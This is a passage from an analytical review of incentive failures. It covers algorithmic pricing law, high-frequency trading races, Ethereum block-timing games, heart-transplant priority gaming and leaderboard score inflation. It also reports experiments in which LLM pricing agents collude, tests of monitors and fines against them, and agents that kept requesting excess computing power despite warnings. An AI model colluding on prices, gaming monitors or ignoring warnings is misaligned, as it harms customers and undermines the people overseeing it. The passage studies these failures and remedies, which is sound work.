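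*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices in practice as "now substantial". That seems fair, at least for some markets. The German data are the best evidence of movement toward higher prices, because margins rose after adoption and with a delay. It is much harder to say whether the stations reached an equilibrium, since nobody outside them knows what undercutting would have earned. Brown and MacKay use a model, rather than field data, to show that a harmful equilibrium can exist without collusion. None of this work tracks high prices long enough to show that they persist.

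### What the law requires

High prices are not illegal in themselves. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits a "contract, combination . . ., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade" (quoted in Judge McKee's 2026 opinion for a federal appeals court), so it generally doesn't cover tacit collusion.

In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) explains why courts accept this limit. Competitors facing the same costs will often charge the same price, so parallel prices are weak evidence of collusion, and a ban could punish firms for sensible pricing. Sethi argues that these reasons don't hold for algorithms and that existing law can cover them. Clark and Ershov give a practical reason to treat algorithms differently, which is that an authority could inspect a program's pricing rule in its code or test it on simulated price cuts, whereas a human's collusive strategy is hidden.

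American enforcers have not gone that far. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the Justice Department was still analysing pricing software under the ordinary rules on agreements in November 2026.

Two articles of the EU's main treaty could apply to pricing algorithms. Article 101 requires an agreement or a "concerted practice", a looser form of coordination between firms. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing And AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* notes that programs which discover high prices independently fit this requirement badly. Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position and needs no agreement. The European Commission's September 2026 guidelines confirm that two or more firms can hold such a position together. Dominance alone isn't an offence, so the Commission must also find conduct that distorts competition and has no objective justification. White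 & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* reports that the guidelines acknowledge that Article 102 has rarely been enforced against tacit coordination, but leave the option open and give algorithms as an example.

Since April 2026, a German law has let petrol stations raise prices only once a day. The law, which Rengier and Preetz describe in *Tackling High Fuel Prices* (2026), also lets the competition authority impose remedies in any sector where an inquiry finds that competition is deficient. The first results, reported in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins* (2026), cover about 15,000 stations over 28 days around the date the pricing rule took effect. Petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, though the increase was already fading within that period, and there was no significant effect for diesel.

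### Software that pools competitors' secrets

The best-known lawsuits over pricing software concern a different situation, in which competitors give confidential data to the same vendor. If they do so on the understanding that the vendor will use everyone's data to recommend prices to all of them, they may have made an agreement. If so, they broke a rule, and the case provides no evidence of how independent programs behave.

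Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus among American courts that antitrust claims over pricing algorithms can go forward if they allege that competitors pooled confidential information, and fail otherwise. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit by hotel guests in Atlantic City, who say that casino-hotels fixed room prices through a shared software provider. The guests alleged that the hotels supplied current private data on prices and occupancy, knew that their competitors were doing the same, and nearly always followed the software's recommendations. The court did not find that the hotels fixed prices. The only other appeals court to consider such a claim had upheld its dismissal (Covington, *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Lawsuit*, 2026).

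The Justice Department has taken the same approach to RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. A November 2025 consent judgment bars RealPage from using real-time, granular pricing data, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Collusion By Code* (2026). These cases don't cover two landlords who each run their own program on public data, even if their rents end up just as high.

### Why stock traders race

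Stock exchanges have an incentive failure that is easier to analyse, because the rules are precise and the exchange records every attempt to trade. Most exchanges run continuous trading and process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Some firms post standing offers to buy and sell, which let investors trade whenever they like. When public news changes what a share is worth, those offers are briefly out of date. The firms that posted them hurry to cancel, while others hurry to trade at the old price. Even if everyone learns the news at the same instant, the exchange has to process one message first.

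Suppose six equally fast firms trade a share. One posts offers at a distance *h* from the share's value, so that each investor who trades pays it *h* cents. Nine investors trade for every piece of news, and each piece of news moves the value by 5 cents. The posting firm wins the race to cancel only one time in six. Otherwise it loses 5 − *h*. Its average earnings for each piece of news are therefore

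9*h* − (5/6)(5 − *h*).

Each of the other five firms wins the race one time in six and earns (1/6)(5 − *h*). Any of them could post offers instead, so in equilibrium the two activities must pay the same. Setting the two payoffs equal gives 9*h* = 5 − *h*, so *h* is half a cent. The nine investors pay 4.5 cents in total, which equals the prize in the race.

The answer would still be half a cent with ten firms or a hundred. More competition, the usual remedy for high profits, doesn't work here because it splits the prize into smaller shares without making trading cheaper.

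Firms win a larger share by being faster. Suppose two equally fast firms split prizes worth $10 million a year, and either can spend $3 million a year on a faster connection that wins every race against a slower firm.

| | Rival keeps the old connection | Rival buys the faster one |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old connection | $5 million | $0 |
| Buy the faster one | $7 million | $2 million |

Buying speed is better for each firm whatever its rival does, so both buy it and each earns $2 million instead of $5 million. They face the same choice when the technology next improves. An agreement to stop buying speed would save the firms $6 million a year, but investors would still pay the $10 million.

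Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, cites a privately built $300 million cable from 2010 that cut the round trip for a message between New York and Chicago from 16 milliseconds to 13. Within a few years, microwave links were faster.

### Profits that competition did not remove

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) uses exchange data accurate to the millisecond to compare two ways of investing in the S&P 500 index of American shares, a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. The two prices move together almost perfectly at the timescale of human traders, but hardly at all over a millisecond. When one price moves first, traders can briefly profit by buying or selling the other investment before its price catches up.

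Between 2005 and 2011, the median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds to 7 milliseconds. The typical profit per opportunity stayed about the same, and their frequency depended on price volatility rather than traders' speed. Seven years of heavy investment had made traders need more speed to win, but had not reduced the profit available.

Ordinary exchange data include successful trades but not the attempts that came too late. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* compares this to seeing a race's winner and none of the losers. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used message data from the London Stock Exchange. These data include failed attempts to trade and to cancel, so the researchers could identify moments when several firms went after the same offer and some lost.

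Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute for each stock in the FTSE 100 index of large British companies, or roughly 500 a day. The races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. They made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

An average race is worth only about half a tick, the smallest amount by which a price can change. Across all trading, races cost investors about half a basis point, or $50 on every $1 million traded. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%, and that the races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. The London figures are direct measurements, but they come from about nine weeks of 2015. The global figure is based on the assumption that other exchanges resemble London's, and the 17% depends on how traders would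 behave under rules they have never faced.

Together, these findings are stronger evidence than the pricing studies provide. The harmful equilibrium follows from the exchange's rules, firms in the Chicago and New York data kept getting faster, and the profits persisted through years of competition. No firm had to deceive anyone or break a rule. The harm to any one investor is small, though, and a market can work well for most purposes while that harm continues.

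### Trading in batches

Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with *frequent batch auctions*. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, then match them at a single price that balances supply and demand. In an earlier version, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) suggested an interval of one second.

If shares trade in auctions held every tenth of a second, a firm that is a millionth of a second faster than its rivals benefits only when news arrives in the last millionth of a second before an auction, which is 0.001% of the time. Firms that notice the same out-of-date offer also have to outbid one another for it. If a share offered at $10.02 is suddenly worth $10.06, their bids push the price up to $10.06, so the firm that posted the offer loses nothing and no longer needs to charge investors for the risk that its offers go out of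 date.

Defenders of fast trading reply that it has made markets more efficient and easier to trade in, as Romero reports. That is a good argument against banning fast computers, which batch auctions don't do. A more specific objection is that investors would have to wait for the next auction and wouldn't know their exact price in advance. An exchange that switched alone would also have to persuade traders to leave markets where they can trade at once. And exchanges earn money by selling fast data and space for traders' computers next to their own, so they have a financial reason to keep the speed race going.

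The closest thing to a full-scale test of batch auctions is the Taiwan Stock Exchange's move away from them in March 2020, when it switched from matching orders every five seconds to continuous trading. The pandemic crash hit markets in the same month, so a simple comparison of trading costs before and after can't isolate the effect of the rule change. Five seconds is also fifty times the interval Budish and colleagues proposed, long enough for the delay itself to be a real disadvantage.

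## Field data on reward and ranking schemes

On the Ethereum blockchain, the participant whose turn it is to add transactions to the record can earn more by adding them late. The resulting harm comes from a published reward formula. Administrators of many other systems also award money or rank based on something participants can influence. The American waiting list for donor hearts and a public ranking of AI models have had similar problems.

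### The value of a late block

Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots. For each slot, the protocol picks one *validator*, a participant who has put down a deposit, to propose a block of transactions. It also picks a committee of other validators, about 32,000 in 2024, to vote on the block. The proposer is supposed to publish at the start of the slot. Committee members vote when they see a valid block or four seconds into the slot, whichever comes first. If fewer than 40% of them vote for the block, the next proposer can drop it, and the first proposer earns nothing from it.

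Waiting pays because of *maximal extractable value* (MEV), the profit available from choosing which pending transactions go into a block and in what order. Most proposers leave that work to specialised builders, who bid through intermediaries called relays for the right to fill the block. The bids rise over time because new transactions keep arriving. *Time is Money* (Schwarz-Schilling, Saleh and colleagues, 2023) found an average rise of 0.0065 ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency) per second in more than 150 million bids that builders placed through one relay in March and April 2023.

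In their model this value builds up from one block to the next, so a proposer's income also depends on when the previous block came out. At 0.0065 ETH a second, and leaving aside fixed rewards and lost blocks, a proposer earns:

| | Publishes on time | Waits two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Previous proposer published on time | 0.078 ETH (12 seconds' worth) | 0.091 ETH (14 seconds' worth) |
| Previous proposer waited two seconds | 0.065 ETH (10 seconds' worth) | 0.078 ETH (12 seconds' worth) |

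Waiting adds 0.013 ETH in both rows, and the next proposer loses the same amount. If every proposer waits two seconds, each again earns 12 seconds' worth, but the committee has two seconds less to receive each block. *Timing Games*, a post by caspar and mike on a forum for Ethereum researchers, calls this a prisoner's dilemma.

The risk of losing the block limits how long a proposer waits. A proposer who can earn 0.091 ETH by waiting, instead of 0.078, gains on average if waiting adds less than a one-in-seven chance of earning nothing. Schwarz-Schilling and colleagues found that blocks signed in the first two seconds collected nearly all the votes. Support fell steeply for blocks signed later, and many of them got less than half the votes.

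The committee could in principle stop the delays. Schwarz-Schilling and colleagues prove that any publishing time within the slot can be an equilibrium if voters reject blocks that come later. Voters are paid only when they agree with the majority, so a voter gains nothing by accepting a block that the others reject, and loses money by rejecting a late block that the others accept. The four-second deadline holds largely because it is the default setting in the software that validators run.

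### From prediction to practice

*Time is Money* concluded that proposers could earn more by delaying but were not yet exploiting this. The median proposer committed to a bid 0.77 seconds into the slot, and the signing process accounted for about three-quarters of the time between a bid becoming available and the proposer's signature. The paper suggested that proposers might not know about the opportunity or that social norms might be holding them back, but it did not expect ignorance or norms to protect the system for long. It recommended analysing validators as "honest-but-rational", much like the rational participants in the BAR model.

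By August 2024 at least one large validator operator, Kiln, was deliberately proposing its blocks late. *On Attestations, Block Propagation, and Timing Games* found that Kiln's blocks appeared later and later, until they came 3 to 3.5 seconds into the slot. About 10% of the committee, or some 3,200 validators, then voted for the wrong block and lost the part of their reward that depends on identifying the latest block. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (Sarenche, Tas and colleagues, 2024) puts that part at a quarter of what a voter can earn.

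*An analysis of attestation timings in a 6-s slot* examined a week of blocks from August 2025. One block in twenty arrived more than 3.3 seconds into the slot. Slow connections can't explain most of the lateness, because 95% of the monitoring computers' records show a block arriving within about 0.8 seconds of a relay publishing it. *Let Leaders Play Games* (Rasheed, Desai and Gujar, 2026) cites observations that the most profitable delay in practice is 2.5 to 3 seconds.

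The number of operators that have followed is less clear. ethPandaOps' *Timing Games* (2026) scored 453 validator operators and other entities on a week of blocks from January 2026, and classed 18 as suspect because their typical block arrived at least two standard deviations later than average. About ten would fall in that range if the scores were normally distributed. The scores are also relative, so they would not change if every operator waited another second. They can identify unusually late operators but not a general drift toward later blocks.

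The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison for the whole network uses two different samples. In May 2023, 75% of blocks reached the researchers' computers within two seconds. *Is the slot-0 reorg cost fixable?* studied 21 months of data ending in 2026, focusing on the first slot in each group of 32, and found that only 39% of the surviving blocks in that slot arrived within two seconds. The first slot is the slowest, so the comparison exaggerates the change.

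The same study found that deliberate waiting added little. Blocks from relays arrived only about 0.19 seconds later than blocks that proposers built themselves. A reply to the study disputes this, arguing that relays now routinely use the full second that the software allows them. Some proposers build their own block only after the relays fail to offer enough, so they would start a second late. The study would then have compared one delayed group with another and underestimated the effect.

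Some lateness is accidental. In August 2025, researchers noticed that Kiln's votes were arriving late and contacted the company, which found and corrected a mistake in its software settings.

The predicted drift did happen, at least among some operators. The chain has still kept working. In the week from August 2025, only 207 of about 51,000 slots went without a block. The drift mainly hurts small operators and voters who miss late blocks. *On Proposer Timing Games and Economies of Scale* calculates that an operator with 30% of all validators can wait 0.8 seconds longer at the same risk than one with 5%, provided it coordinates its validators so that none votes against its block.

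beaconcha.in's *MEV Timing Games* cites estimates that the best timing raises a validator's return by only about 1% to 2%. But operators compete for customers who compare returns. One participant in the discussion of caspar and mike's post described the choice as losing clients now or risking a rather hypothetical harm to the network later. The practice would spread even if no operator changed its mind about it, because customers would move to the operators with the highest returns.

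### Whether a late block breaks a rule

Under Ethereum's validator specification, validators are "expected to propose" a block at the beginning of their slot. *Time Moves Faster When There is Nothing You Anticipate* (Öz, Kraner and colleagues, 2023) accordingly describes delay as "stepping outside the honest validator specs". Sarenche and colleagues write that validators who delay "do not strictly violate the protocol rules". Two of these researchers had also worked on *Time is Money*, which treats delay as a departure from the honest specification, so the disagreement is partly over which document counts as the rules. beaconcha.in calls the practice legal within the protocol because nobody forfeits a deposit for it.

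The specification attaches no penalty to publishing a block at three seconds, so Holmes's bad man, who cares only about penalties, would see no rule against it. Late blocks are an incentive failure if the rules are only what the protocol enforces. If the rules also include the specification's expectations, publishing late breaks them, though this is very hard to prove.

In an example from caspar and mike, a penalty based on arrival times would punish an honest proposer more than a strategic one. Bob, who lives in Australia, asks an American relay for a block as soon as the slot begins, but his messages travel slowly and his block comes out after 0.6 seconds. Charlie, in the United States, deliberately waits half a second before asking, and with his fast connection he could still publish before Bob. In a reply, an operator added that a company could gain the extra time without altering any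 software by moving its machines further from the relay.

*Timing Games in Responsive Consensus Protocols* (Alpturer, Babel and Saraf, 2025) proposes paying proposers less the longer they take. The block reward would fall steadily and reach zero when validators give up waiting. If MEV grows by μ per second and the block reward falls by *b* per second, waiting another second changes the proposer's income from that block by μ − *b*, so a steep enough decline removes the immediate gain. The protocol has no trustworthy clock, so validators would report how long each block took. The protocol would rank the reports from shortest to longest and use the one at a set position, which stops a few false reports from changing the result.

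The proposal suits blockchains in which a new round starts as soon as the last one ends, because prompt proposers speed up the whole system and everyone collects more fixed rewards per hour. Alpturer and colleagues prove that publishing promptly and reporting honestly is an equilibrium on such blockchains, as long as the designer sets the rewards correctly and no single participant controls too much of the stake. Ethereum's slots last 12 seconds however fast the proposer is, so prompt publishing would not earn its validators more fixed rewards per hour. Well-connected validators would also gain more than they do now, though the simulations suggest the difference is small.

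Rasheed and colleagues would instead have two proposers compete for each slot, with rewards that favour the block that reaches voters first. Neither proposer gains by waiting if both have equally good connections, but if one is extremely slow, the other has almost no competition and can delay much as before.

### New priority tiers for donor hearts

On 18 October 2018 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant waiting list, replaced its three priority tiers for adult heart patients with six. According to OPTN (2019), the aims included separating the most urgent patients more precisely and reducing geographic differences in access to donors.

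A patient's tier depends partly on the treatment doctors choose. A patient on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs, can qualify for Status 1, the highest tier. A patient with an intra-aortic balloon pump, which inflates and deflates inside the main artery to help the heart, can qualify for Status 2 if test results also show that the heart is failing badly. According to *Complications and Status Upgrades among Adult Heart Transplant Candidates with Durable LVADs*, stable patients with a long-term implanted pump (LVAD) used to have the second-highest priority and now start at Status 4. A centre can also ask a regional board for an exception if it believes a patient's need is as urgent as that of patients in a higher tier.

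Doctors changed their treatments quickly. In *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers*, Parker, Chung and colleagues compared about 1,600 patients who joined the list in the months after the change with a similar number who joined before it. The share with a balloon pump rose by 4 percentage points, the share on ECMO by 1.2 and the share with an exception request by 12. The share on low doses of heart-stimulating drugs, a milder treatment, fell by 18 points.

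If treatment had stayed the same, about 6% of patients would have joined the heart transplant list in the top two tiers. *Between-center variation in high-priority listing status under the new heart allocation policy*, by Ran, Chung and colleagues, puts the actual figure above 25%, so roughly three-quarters of the patients in those tiers were there because of changes in treatment or exceptions. *Geographic Variation in Candidate Listing Behavior Under the New Heart Allocation Policy*, a 2021 abstract from the same team, reports that use of the top tiers exceeded expectations at almost every centre.

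*Use of exception status listing and related outcomes* (2023) notes that the 2018 policy change was meant to reduce exceptions, but *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* puts them at 30% to 40% of listings, with boards approving more than 95% of requests. The boards review requests retrospectively, so some patients receive a heart before anyone has decided whether they qualified.

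### Gaming or better care

*Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* offers the most favourable evidence. It compares urgent patients not on ECMO from the four years to July 2018 with similar patients from January 2019 to January 2023.

| Urgent patients not on ECMO | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Had a balloon pump | 12% | 42% |
| Time on the waiting list | 71 days | 19 days |
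| Died while waiting | 19% | 7% |
| Alive three years after transplant | 86% | 85% |

These patients clearly did better while they waited, and their survival afterwards hardly changed. A balloon pump also has practical advantages for a short wait. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, a review of how centres keep patients alive until transplant, points out that doctors can insert one through an artery near the shoulder, so the patient can walk and exercise.

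But faster transplants reduce deaths on the list whether or not the pump did any medical good, because patients spend less time waiting. Every patient who moves up also moves ahead of someone else, so judging the policy requires counting deaths among everyone who needed a heart, including LVAD patients who now start in a lower tier. Evidence on survival after surgery is also mixed. Among 15,631 patients in a wider sample that included higher-risk recipients, one-year survival fell from 92.1% to 87.5%.

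Other findings suggest that doctors were responding to the tiers. Patients with balloon pumps did not differ significantly from those who received them before 2018. The increase appeared in cardiac intensive care units at transplant centres, with no general shift in how such units treated heart failure. If doctors had learned that the pumps worked better than they had thought, use should have risen elsewhere too.

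*Impact of the new heart allocation policy on patients* covers people with stiff or thickened heart muscle or heart defects from birth, whom these devices do not generally help. They typically joined the list at Status 4 and received their hearts at Status 2, apparently because they were given balloon pumps. Their transplant rates generally rose, and their short-term results did not worsen.

*Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* found that patients with exceptions in the top two tiers died less often while waiting than patients who met the standard criteria, which suggests they were less urgent. But their death rate was much closer to that of their own tier than to that of the tiers below, so the study concluded that they were in roughly the right tier.

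A doctor who inserts a balloon pump to move a patient up the list may be gaming the rule and also giving that patient the best available care, because the best treatment is a heart. The doctor need not exaggerate anything or put money before medicine. If other centres use pumps freely, a doctor who holds back leaves a patient further behind. But when almost every centre does this, the top tiers fill up and become less useful for finding the patients who would die soonest. This is a clear case of Goodhart's law, with a treatment serving as the measure of illness. There is strong evidence that the rule changed treatment, but less that patients as a group ended up worse off.

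OPTN has since approved one partial correction. LVAD patients will move up to Status 3 after six years with the device and Status 2 after eight. Many patients and transplant programmes objected that this is too long to wait with a device that can cause serious complications.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns millions of these votes into scores much like chess ratings, and developers advertise high rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few large companies had been testing many private versions of a model before release and could then publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions in the period before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

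Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical. Suppose chance variation in the votes gives each score a standard error of 10 points. The best of ten identical versions would score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. Counting only votes cast after the choice would remove this error.

When the versions really differ, there is another problem that fresh votes can't remove. The developer picks the version that Arena visitors like best, and those visitors may prefer a chatty or flattering style that is weak evidence of ability elsewhere. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. In their experiment, training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate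 on a test that resembles the Arena.

LMArena, the ranking's operator, disputed the analysis. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models was public and that any developer could submit more of them. It argued that if one company chose to run more tests, that did not mean LMArena had treated another unfairly. It also objected that the paper's simulations treated the best version's lead as luck, when a developer might have found a version that people really preferred.

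That defence is partly persuasive, but Llama 4 shows its limits. An experimental version of the Maverick model, which Meta had tuned for conversation, ranked second, while the version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd. LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected from developers, and it tightened the policy in early April, about three weeks before the paper appeared. After the paper appeared, LMArena said it would also change how often the site shows each model. It declined the call to publish scores for unreleased models, arguing that the public couldn't use those models.

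### Evidence from cases that went wrong

The heart policy provides the best evidence of causation. One rule changed nationwide on one day, and within months doctors had moved toward the treatments it favoured. Researchers could also estimate how many patients would have qualified if treatment had stayed the same. Medicine was also changing gradually for other reasons, but that does not easily explain a sudden jump that occurred only at transplant centres.

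Ethereum has no such date, and there is no second Ethereum without MEV to compare it with. But researchers measured the value of waiting and published their warning in 2023, before the later measurements, so they could not have fitted the explanation to the result, as people can when they search a past failure for a bad incentive. The Arena evidence is weaker on this point because Singh and colleagues studied practices that were already under way. It is good evidence that a score could lose its meaning, since the public version of Maverick ranked 30 places below the one that had made headlines.

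None of this shows how often reward schemes fail, because people wrote about these three after something had gone wrong or looked likely to. If a country runs 1,000 schemes, someone who collects striking failures could gather 20 similar examples whether 20 schemes had failed badly or 800. A search for failures would also miss the hospitals' clearinghouse, which has lasted for decades.

Estimating the rate of incentive failures would require a list of schemes drawn up before anyone knew how they had turned out, such as every change to organ allocation over 20 years. Researchers would then have to follow every scheme on the list, including those where nothing notable happened.

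Almost every heart transplant centre used the top tiers more than expected within about a year and a half, whereas the clearest record of deliberate delay on Ethereum concerns one company. Different stakes may explain part of this contrast. A validator that publishes on time gives up perhaps 1% or 2% of its return, while a patient whose doctor avoids the top tiers may not get a heart.

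## Trials of changed rules and enforcement

If incentives cause a failure, changing what participants earn should change the outcome even when the participants stay the same. Instructions that don't change earnings should have much less effect. For example, Huang and colleagues' agents kept requesting too much computing power despite warnings. Several experiments from 2026 compare these two approaches, and American energy regulators have faced the same problem in a real market.

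### A ban with and without fines

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reused the quantity-setting market in which Lin and colleagues had seen language models specialise in different products. Two firms each choose how much of each of two products to make. A product sells for 100 − *Q*/2 dollars, where *Q* is the total amount of it that the two firms make. Each product costs one firm $40 a unit to make and the other firm $50, and each firm has the lower cost for one product.

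Some pairs of agents played without governance. Others read a fixed text that forbade collusion and dividing the market. A third group played under a *governance graph*, a public list of the states a firm can be in and the events that move it from one to another.

Every firm starts as Active. A monitoring program checks public data for signs of coordination, such as firms changing output together or each dominating one product. The first detection moves a firm to Warning, which costs nothing. Further detections move it to Fined, where it loses 35% of a round's profit, then 75%, then 100%, and never less than $200. The last resort is Suspended, which shuts the firm out of the market for several rounds. Warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm can also earn credits for two rounds of improvement and return to Active through a state called Credited. The long-lived commons that Ostrom studied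 also used penalties that started small and rose.

A selfish firm has reason to comply if

*pS* ≥ Δπ,

where *p* is the chance of punishment, *S* is the expected loss from it and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the market's Nash equilibrium, each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each made only its cheaper product and restricted output like a monopolist, it would earn $1,800, so Δπ is $356. A single fine of 35% would cost $630 and deter collusion if its probability were at least 56%. A fine of 100% would need a probability of only 20%.

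Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), with 90 runs under each regime.

| | No governance | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs scoring 3 or 4 | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs scoring 4 | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |

The graph lowered the average score by 1.28 standard deviations, and the score fell for all six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The written ban had no reliable effect. It lowered the score for two copies of Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for two copies of GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60.

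The threat of fines alone was not enough. The program issued 427 fines, nearly five per run, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or penalty. Governed firms also read an updated notice about their status every round, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the fines from that of the reminders.

A larger doubt concerns the scores, which measure how the firms divide production and not what customers pay. Applying the scoring rules to four possible outcomes shows the difference:

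| Each firm's output of its cheaper and dearer product | Price | Profit per firm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 and 26.7 (equilibrium) | $63.33 | $1,444 | 0 |
| 60 and 0 | $70.00 | $1,800 | 4 |
| 80 and 5 | $57.50 | $1,438 | 4 |
| 30 and 30 | $70.00 | $1,500 | 0 |

Lin and colleagues' agents often settled near 80 and 5, which counts as severe collusion although customers pay less than in equilibrium. If both firms make 30 of each product, customers pay the cartel's price and the score is zero. The monitoring program might still catch these firms, because it also checks for outputs that stay nearly identical. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that firms might learn to game the program's fixed thresholds. The experiment is good evidence that enforced penalties changed what the agents did, but weaker evidence that customers would gain.

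### Hidden penalties and a third seller

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, measured prices directly, using the pricing game and both sets of instructions from Fish and colleagues with the model DeepSeek-V3.1. One remedy was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. Another was a penalty that the agents knew nothing about. Each seller's profit became

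π − φ*X*,

where π is its ordinary profit, φ is a chance of detection that rises with the average price, and *X* is the overcharge it has accumulated. The agents saw only the final figure. The third remedy added a seller that set random prices around the competitive level of $1.47.

| | Price with profit wording | Price index | Runs above the competitive price | Price index with sales wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
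| No remedy | $1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | −0.17 |
| Warning | $1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | −0.04 |
| Hidden penalty | $1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | −0.09 |
| Random third seller | $1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | −0.57 |

(The last row uses a competitive price of $1.38, which allows for the extra seller.)

The hidden penalty is the clearest test of the effect of payoffs in this group of experiments, because it gave the agents no instruction. Garra searched their plans and found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator, yet prices fell almost to the competitive level. The warning, which changed only the instructions, achieved about two-thirds of that reduction. With one model and seven runs for each combination, the difference between the two remedies could be partly chance, and Garra calls the estimates exploratory.

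The sales wording kept prices below the competitive level without a regulator. But a firm chooses its own instructions and has little reason to pick wording that lowers its profits when its rival uses it too.

The third seller had the largest effect, but it changed more than the incentive to collude. It took customers from both firms in every round, as any new competitor would. The original sellers then charged less than their most profitable price, so part of the reduction came from a pricing error that benefited customers.

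### Stopping a bank run

Fines suit a system in which participants gain from bad behaviour whatever others do. In a bank run, it can already be an equilibrium for all depositors to leave their money in the bank, but each needs some assurance that the others will do so.

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) uses a test environment called FRAIL, which includes a simulated bank with 15 depositors over 12 rounds. If enough depositors leave their money in, the bank survives and pays a return of about 11% on deposits. If many withdraw, it must sell assets early at a discount, and it fails when it runs out of cash or owes more than it owns. In a second scenario, eight lenders decide whether to renew loans to a borrower whose assets pay out later. In a third, a project needs pledges from 14 of 15 backers and refunds everyone if it falls short.

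Fu and colleagues compared three ways for agents to make commitments that the simulation then enforced. In the first, the bank, borrower or project founder offered to pay participants who promised not to leave. In the second, it asked for the same promise without payment, and signers could leave after giving notice. In the third, participants formed their own coalition, saw one another's positions and voted on whether to show outsiders the total committed. Seven models played each version five times, with these failure rates:

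| | No mechanism | Paid commitments | Unpaid agreements | Participant-led coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 77% | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Loan renewal | 83% | 49% | 37% | 43% |
| Crowdfunding | 23% | 3% | 14% | 14% |

Paying people to stay worked worst in the two environments where a rush to leave could destroy the institution. The promised payments counted as debts and brought the bank closer to insolvency, so it offered them sparingly. The free arrangements attracted more commitments. Coalitions beat unpaid agreements by only one bank run in 35, so it is uncertain which of the two works better.

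The average of 26% also combines very different results across models. Five models survived all 25 of their bank runs with coalitions, while the two GPT models survived one of ten. This difference, like Chen's finding that no rule was a safe default for every model, makes it risky to choose a remedy after testing it on a single model.

The timing of commitments seems to matter. When agents committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds, 82% of runs succeeded, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. Early commitment may not explain the whole difference, because groups already inclined to stay may also have committed sooner.

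The design may exaggerate how often banks fail. Agents reported a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation then used that probability to choose the action at random. A depositor who reports 5% in every round has a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point in 12 rounds. A commitment removes this risk by locking the money in. But the lock can't explain the whole difference, because even depositors who had not committed reported only about a 20% chance of withdrawing when coalitions were available, while the figure without any mechanism rose toward 53%.

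### Eight versions of a marketplace

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, set up a barter market among 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could make one of three goods. Each unit it made lowered its payoff by 1, and each unit it consumed of the other two goods raised its payoff by 3. An agent could take a partner's goods and deliver nothing in return. The agents could always exchange messages. The market ran for 200 rounds, and Ng and Shen added 16 scripted cheats in three stages, starting in round 51.

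| Mechanism | How it works | Gain per honest agent, rounds 1–50 | Gain, all 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | If both traders opt in, neither can cheat | 359 | 1,556 |
| Rewiring | Agents choose their trading partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| Governance graph | A program warns, fines and suspends cheats | 318 | 1,288 |
| None | Messages only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Traders can sign terms with a penalty for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
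| Reputation | Everyone sees each agent's trading score | 283 | 1,105 |
| Complaints | Victims pay a fee to accuse a cheat | 206 | 852 |
| Paid punishment | An agent spends 1 to cost another agent 3 | 189 | 685 |

Four of the seven mechanisms did worse than having no mechanism. Paid punishment seems to have done harm, perhaps because agents punished one another or traded less. Ng and Shen attribute its poor result to free-riding, since each agent would rather let others pay to punish cheats. But if agents had simply ignored the option, the market should have performed about as well as the one without it. Instead, it was already far behind in the first 50 rounds, before any scripted cheats arrived. Contracts clearly discouraged trade, which fell from 12,563 exchanges to 2,717.

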